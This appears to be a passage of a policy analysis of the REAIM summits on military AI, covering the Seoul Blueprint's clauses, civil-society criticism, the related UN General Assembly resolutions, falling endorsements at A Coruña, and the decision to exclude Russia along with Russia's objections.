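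Several clauses match concerns governments had raised in the regional consultations. In clause 5, endorsing states stress the need for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers the information behind the decision as well as the final order to launch. Only some African and Asian governments are known to have raised nuclear issues at the consultations, so the clause does not reflect a common demand.

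UNIDIR had found agreement across regions on capacity-building, and the Blueprint reflects this more closely, with two clauses on the subject. Clause 15 describes it as necessary for developing countries to participate fully in the discussions, and in clause 16 states commit to cooperating on it. But the text does not mention funding, a deadline or an institution to provide the training.

Clause 7 also contains a smaller match. Its list of legal frameworks that may apply includes human rights law, which was a priority for Latin American and Caribbean states, and "regional instruments", such as the charter that African states had stressed.

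Other concerns barely appear in the Blueprint. It does not mention policing or border security, which had taken up much of the meeting in Santiago. Armed groups came up in every region, but the text refers to them only in connection with weapons of mass destruction and, more vaguely, as "irresponsible actors" who should not obtain military AI. It also avoids the dispute about a treaty. Clause 18 calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach", and clause 19 lists the existing forums and calls for them to complement one another.

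A match with the consultations does not show that they caused the document's wording. Afina credited South Korea with distilling the regions' views into the document, but the negotiating drafts are not public. Governments could have raised the same points directly in the negotiations or taken them from other diplomacy. That summer, for example, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building.

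### The objection from Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the programme before the summit began. It said REAIM was "also an industry event", pointing to the exhibition and to companies developing AI-based weapons. In its view, the summit prioritised the concerns of armed forces and the defence and technology industries, which have an interest in wider military use of AI.

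The campaign wanted governments to talk about systems already in use. It cited a system that had suggested human targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, and US systems that had identified targets in Iraq and Syria. It saw little use in discussing what "responsible" meant if states could not decide whether such practice was acceptable. It also warned states not to let REAIM distract them from a binding treaty, and urged them to open negotiations on one through the General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block a decision.

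The organisers argued that military AI needs a broad and practical forum. In the opening speech, Cho said that the technology moves too fast for states to govern alone, and that bringing together different kinds of expertise was REAIM's "unique strength". The foreign ministry called the summit "the most comprehensive and inclusive platform" on the subject in a release on the opening session. A good argument for including companies is that their engineers would have to build systems whose results a soldier can understand and trace.

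This answers the complaint about industry's presence better than the one about its influence. The organisers gave companies a place to promote their products, and clause 12 stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. The Blueprint mentions decision-support systems but does not assess any actual use of them. Because the United States was expected to endorse the text, it could hardly have condemned US practice.

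The charge that REAIM distracts from treaty talks is weaker. Those talks were stalling before REAIM existed, and in November 2026 they again ended without a mandate to negotiate, though the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia, which does not take part in REAIM, had blocked formal negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could also contribute to REAIM, as Garcia did when she helped with the Blueprint. The charge is stronger against opponents of a treaty, such as South Korea.

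### The resolution at the United Nations

The organisers also planned to take a proposal to the General Assembly, though a more modest one than the campaign's. Just Security reported before the summit that the co-hosts would introduce a resolution to put the military use of AI on the Assembly's agenda for the first time. Until then, the Assembly had dealt only with the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. The Netherlands, South Korea and Kenya were in the core group behind the resolution.

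The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed the resolution in November 2024, and the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, which included contributions from states. The resolution did not open treaty negotiations, but it brought military AI to a forum where every UN member has a seat. This addressed the reservation of Brazil, India and South Africa about building norms outside the UN.

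In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, with the same title as the first, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The second resolution called for three days of informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

Civil society groups could take part in these meetings. Privacy International published the recommendations it made to them in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). Stop Killer Robots could call for strong rules against "the automation of violence" in a forum that REAIM's founders had helped to create, but the meetings were informal and fell well short of the negotiations it had asked for in 2024. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described the UN discussions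 as a new forum for governance and norms, in addition to the existing ones.

By October 2026, UNIDIR had announced another forum on military AI, for participants from "every relevant sector". It would be part of a permanent centre that UNIDIR had set up that summer. All five major nuclear powers, including Russia and China, had helped to fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR was also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies. The institute's head was vague about what the forum would do, but the forum's aims overlap with REAIM's, and it has support from Russia and China, which REAIM lacks.

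### Fewer endorsements in A Coruña

Support for REAIM's own documents fell at the next summit. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña endorsed the outcome document on the closing day (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That is about two in five, compared with about two in three in Seoul. The United States joined China in not endorsing it. Later endorsements have brought the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to 45 states, still well below the 61 in 2024.

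The new text, *Pathways to Action*, asks for more specific measures than the Blueprint. It says states should keep records that allow others to trace how a system was built and used, consider risk assessments before deployment, and set up ways to report incidents. It also encourages each government to appoint an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Afina told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

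Relations with Washington were probably the larger cause. Attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to endorse joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn made a similar argument in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* and noted that the US and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS added that the summit had lost momentum because it was delayed from 2025. It rejected the idea that the UN track had drawn support away, because the same two governments sponsored that track. Their sponsorship shows they did not intend the two to compete, but a government with doubts about REAIM could still have preferred the UN.

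The nuclear clause also disappeared. RSIS found this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. But the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan had all endorsed the Blueprint with the clause in it, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Their positions may have hardened since. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained on a separate UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

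At least 28 of the states on the list of 45 are in Europe, while Brazil, India and South Africa are missing. Of the 13 African states that took part in the 2024 consultation in Nairobi, only Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are on the list. Of the 14 Latin American and Caribbean states that met in Santiago, only Chile and Ecuador are on it. RSIS suggested that a fourth summit might have to move away from outcome documents altogether and work on putting limits on military AI into practice.

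## Who was invited and why Russia was not

The organisers invited governments and opened a website where companies, academics, civil society groups and anyone else interested in the subject could register. In an early notice for the REAIM Summit, they wrote that all stakeholders were welcome and that invitations and programmes would follow. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also listed governments among those who could use the website, so official delegations may have had to register too. The organisers do not appear to have published a list of the governments they invited or their criteria for choosing them.

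The first summit had worked the same way. Registration for the summit in The Hague opened on 1 December 2022, eleven weeks before the event, to experts and other interested parties worldwide, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022).

Daum called the Seoul summit a "1.5-track" meeting, meaning that it brought together officials and private experts. Registered academics could follow the panels, but only governments could take part in the ministerial roundtable or endorse the Blueprint. The press reports about Russia concern its government. Neither registration notice mentions a restriction by nationality, and the organisers published no breakdown of participants by country, so it is unknown whether any Russian researchers or companies attended.

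### Why the attendance figures differ

The foreign ministry's final count was 1,952 people from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level. Other totals are mostly rounded or count something else. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) gave 2,000 participants from 90 countries on the opening day, before a final count was possible. A day later, AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) put the number at nearly 100 countries. The ministry's summary of the event gave more than 90 states, but counted those with government representatives at the ministerial roundtable. The following May, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) again used rounded figures and misdated the summit by a day.

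Counts of countries at a summit can exceed counts of governments, because a country may be represented only by a professor or a company. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), a report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the foreign and defence ministers counted 80 government delegations at the summit in The Hague but participants from more than 100 countries. Just Security gave a figure of 57 states for the same summit, which matches the number that had endorsed the Call to Action.

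This also affects estimates of how many states declined to endorse the Blueprint. Subtracting the 61 endorsers from 96 countries leaves 35, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada put the number at 30. The lower figure would make sense if a few of the 96 countries had no official delegation.

### What is known about Russia

The organisers did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024. A week before the first summit, AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) gave the invasion of Ukraine as the reason, and AFP repeated this explanation at the end of the second. Just Security gave the same reason for 2023 and noted that Russia was not invited in 2024 either. The Korea Times was a little less direct, writing that Russia was left out in 2024 "amid international condemnation" of the invasion.

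None of these accounts names an official who gave the reason for leaving out Russia. AFP's 2023 article drew on a briefing that Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, gave to a small group of journalists. The article attributed the reason for inviting China to Dutch officials, but stated the reason for leaving out Russia without attributing it to anyone. Just Security's writers had spoken to diplomats and organisers before the Seoul summit, so they were well placed to know the reason.

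Neither South Korea nor the Netherlands appears to have publicly explained why Russia was not invited. The South Korean ministry's releases before and after the summit do not mention Russia. In July 2022, less than five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Dutch ministers wrote that they wanted an agenda agreed by as broad a group of countries as possible. Their letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), cites the invasion as a reason to invest in the armed forces but does not discuss whom to invite. Neither a second letter, which the Tweede Kamer published three weeks before the first summit, nor the ministers' report after that summit mentions Russia.

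The explanation for why Russia was not invited therefore comes from press and expert accounts. These agree, and nobody seems to have offered a different explanation, so it is very probably correct. It is less clear who made the decision. The Netherlands and South Korea organised both summits and must at least have accepted the decision, but it is unknown whether Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom had a say in 2024.

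The Japan Times contradicts this account, listing Russia with China and Israel among the participating countries that refused to back the Blueprint. China and Israel did take part and refuse, but Russia was not invited. The newspaper probably confused states that declined with states that were absent. It also reported 60 endorsing states, one fewer than the ministry's final count.

There is no comparable evidence about North Korea. The ministry's releases do not mention an invitation, and the articles that report Russia's absence do not discuss North Korea's. An invitation seems unlikely, since Park Jin had cited the North's nuclear and missile programmes as a reason for South Korea's interest in military AI. But this is an inference, and the organisers may never have had to decide formally.

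### China and Ukraine

The organisers treated China differently from Russia. Dutch officials told AFP in 2023 that they had invited China as a key player in technology and AI. It later joined the Singapore consultation and sent a delegation to Seoul. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, China used the ministerial roundtable there to draw attention to its Global Initiative for AI Governance, launched in October 2023. China did not endorse the Blueprint, but its attendance allowed other governments to hear what it preferred.

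Unlike Russia, Ukraine took part and endorsed the Blueprint. The war between the two countries was one of the summit's subjects. General Lee Young-soo, the chief of staff of South Korea's air force, cited it in the first plenary session as evidence that AI had already transformed the battlefield, The Korea Times reported.

The Dutch defence minister used the war as an example again at the third summit. Brekelmans (2026) opened *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* with the day in June 2025 when 117 Ukrainian-built drones took off from hiding places inside Russia, and called it "something remarkable". If Russia had been present, the speech would probably have started an argument about the war.

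### The case for leaving Russia out

The best argument for excluding Russia is based on international law. The Blueprint says that states must use military AI in compliance with the law, above all humanitarian law. Russia had invaded a neighbour, and around the time of the first summit Hoekstra publicly accused it of brutal violations of humanitarian law. Inviting Russia to help define "responsible" conduct could have discredited the term, and would have given Moscow a chance to present itself as a responsible military power while the war continued. Hoekstra is not known to have cited the violations as the reason for the invitation policy, and the rest of the argument is inferred from the summit's purpose.

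The organisers did not apply this standard to every state whose conduct in war was disputed. Israel attended in 2024, although Stop Killer Robots had cited Israel's use of AI in Gaza as the kind of practice the summit should examine. The organisers may have considered Russia's attempt to conquer territory a different kind of breach, but they published no criteria, so it is impossible to tell.

Another argument is that states needed somewhere to make progress without a Russian veto. In a Dutch parliamentary debate (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022), the Socialist MP Jasper van Dijk warned that Russia could easily block rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He asked whether the Netherlands should take an initiative outside the convention, and whether it could use its planned AI conference to work on a treaty. The warning was reasonable,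 since the convention's expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS, decides by consensus.

But this is an argument for a forum without a consensus rule, and REAIM would have had no such rule even if Russia had been invited. A reluctant state could attend and withhold its support, as China did in Seoul. Russia might have weakened the text in the negotiations beforehand or persuaded others not to endorse it, but it could not have vetoed the text.

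The Dutch government did not use Van Dijk's argument either. Hoekstra replied that states would eventually have to agree within the UN and the convention, and that a ban made sense only if almost every state signed up to it. The ministers' July 2022 letter ruled out using the conference to make decisions on autonomous weapons outside the convention.

### The case for inviting it

The main objection to excluding Russia is that it is a major military power fighting a large war in which both sides use AI, and norms on military AI matter most for such states. Just Security wrote that Russia's absence made the summit "not entirely inclusive and universal", but said the open, multi-stakeholder approach could still shape norms. A Russian delegation might have rejected every proposal, but other governments could have questioned it about its practices and learned which principles it would accept.

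The Dutch government made a similar argument about treaties in its answers to an MP's questions (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg*, 2023). The ministers wrote that all the major military powers belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that they very much doubted a new treaty on autonomous weapons could be effective without those powers. They also described REAIM as a broad and inclusive approach, two months after a summit without Russia.

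These positions are compatible. A treaty that binds only some armies may put them at a disadvantage, whereas a non-binding document places little burden on its supporters and can attract more states later. The Dutch ministers regarded the Call to Action as a first step toward their ultimate aim of international agreement on the military use of AI. By their own reasoning, that agreement would eventually need the major powers.

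In answers published by the Dutch House of Representatives in its 2025–26 session, the Dutch government wrote that new agreements on military AI would need the states that develop state-of-the-art AI. This explains why the organisers wanted China, which they had ranked with the United States as the most important player. It is a weaker reason to invite Russia, which matters more for its use of AI in weapons than for developing the most advanced models.

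Excluding Russia also did little to counter REAIM's reputation as a mainly Western initiative. That description was incomplete in 2024, since South Korea, Singapore and Kenya were among the co-hosts and governments from every region attended. But the list of absent powers matched a Western view of the war in Ukraine, and governments that had avoided taking sides could have seen this as a reason to prefer the United Nations.

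### What Russia objects to

Russia set out its position in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General in response to resolution 79/239. It called the GGE the "optimal forum" because it works by consensus and weighs humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia also accepted discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members and makes recommendations. It described the "responsible application" summits as non-inclusive events organised by Western states, with a divisive and "destructive" effect.

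In October 2025 Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, repeated the complaint in the General Assembly's First Committee. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025), he said that a narrow circle was reaching agreements "behind closed doors" and would then ask everyone else to approve them. He also objected that expert bodies created in the same way were producing biased reports. He probably meant the Global Commission on REAIM, whose task was to write guidance for governments.

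Russia developed these points in a working paper for the UN's informal exchanges in June 2026. Russia named REAIM among the "formats with limited membership" that it considered destructive. It asked who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. It argued that the concept of responsible use would let a group of leading states write rules that suited them and held back "undesirable" countries. It also rejected explainability and traceability as subjective, non-legal categories, and opposed bringing human rights law into the discussion.

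Some of the procedural criticism is fair. A group of 35 countries agreed on the Blueprint before the summit, and the Dutch had begun discussing possible outcomes of the first summit with only 17 countries. Governments outside these groups had little chance to change the wording. The claim that REAIM was meant to replace the formal talks is weaker. The Dutch ministers denied it in 2022 and again in 2023, and the organisers took the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia has a seat.

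Russia also understated attendance at the summits. It said the discussions took place without "the vast majority" of UN member states, but people from 96 countries came to Seoul, about half the UN's 193 members. The phrase better describes the share of UN members that did not endorse the Blueprint, which was more than two thirds.

### Whether exclusion caused the hostility

These statements date from 2025 and 2026, after Russia had been left out twice, so the timing fits the idea that exclusion caused the hostility. Russia also complained directly about its absence, calling itself one of the major developers of AI-enabled weapons.

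Much of Russia's position, however, predates the invasion of Ukraine and the first summit. In a paper published by the Tweede Kamer in 2021, the Dutch MP Salima Belhaj placed Russia in a small minority of states that thought existing law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons. The United States was in the same minority but later endorsed both the Call to Action and the Blueprint. Opposition to new law therefore did not stop a state from supporting REAIM, and cannot by itself explain Russia's hostility.

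Russia's objections to other forums are more revealing. In the 2026 paper, Russia opposed a new UN working group open to every member state, citing the cost and the need to negotiate procedures. It also wanted non-governmental participants to have only an advisory role and insisted on consensus. REAIM would not have met these conditions even if Russia had attended. An invitation would have removed the complaint about absence, but not the objections to the forum's design or to the idea of "responsible" AI.

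Russia would probably have criticized REAIM even if invited, but exclusion let it complain of being shut out, which would have been harder if it had declined an invitation. Exclusion also meant that nobody tested how much Russia would agree to. In its 2025 submission, Russia accepts that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, that operators need training and that a person must be able to deactivate a system. These points are close to parts of the Blueprint, although Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control.

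### Russia after the Seoul summit

Russia does not say in its two papers how it voted on resolution 79/239. In 2025 it only noted that the resolution had been adopted. A year later it listed the resolution among texts that some countries had voted against or distanced themselves from, and argued that such texts were a poor basis for cooperation. This suggests that Russia did not support the resolution. It still contributed to the resulting report and sent its working paper to the exchanges that followed.

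It is unclear whether Spain invited Russia to the A Coruña summit in February 2026. Russia did not endorse the outcome document, and four months later it criticized REAIM as sharply as before. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described the UN process as more formal than REAIM and more inclusive of states. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had left Russia out of their own summits, helped create a forum that includes it by sponsoring UN resolutions.
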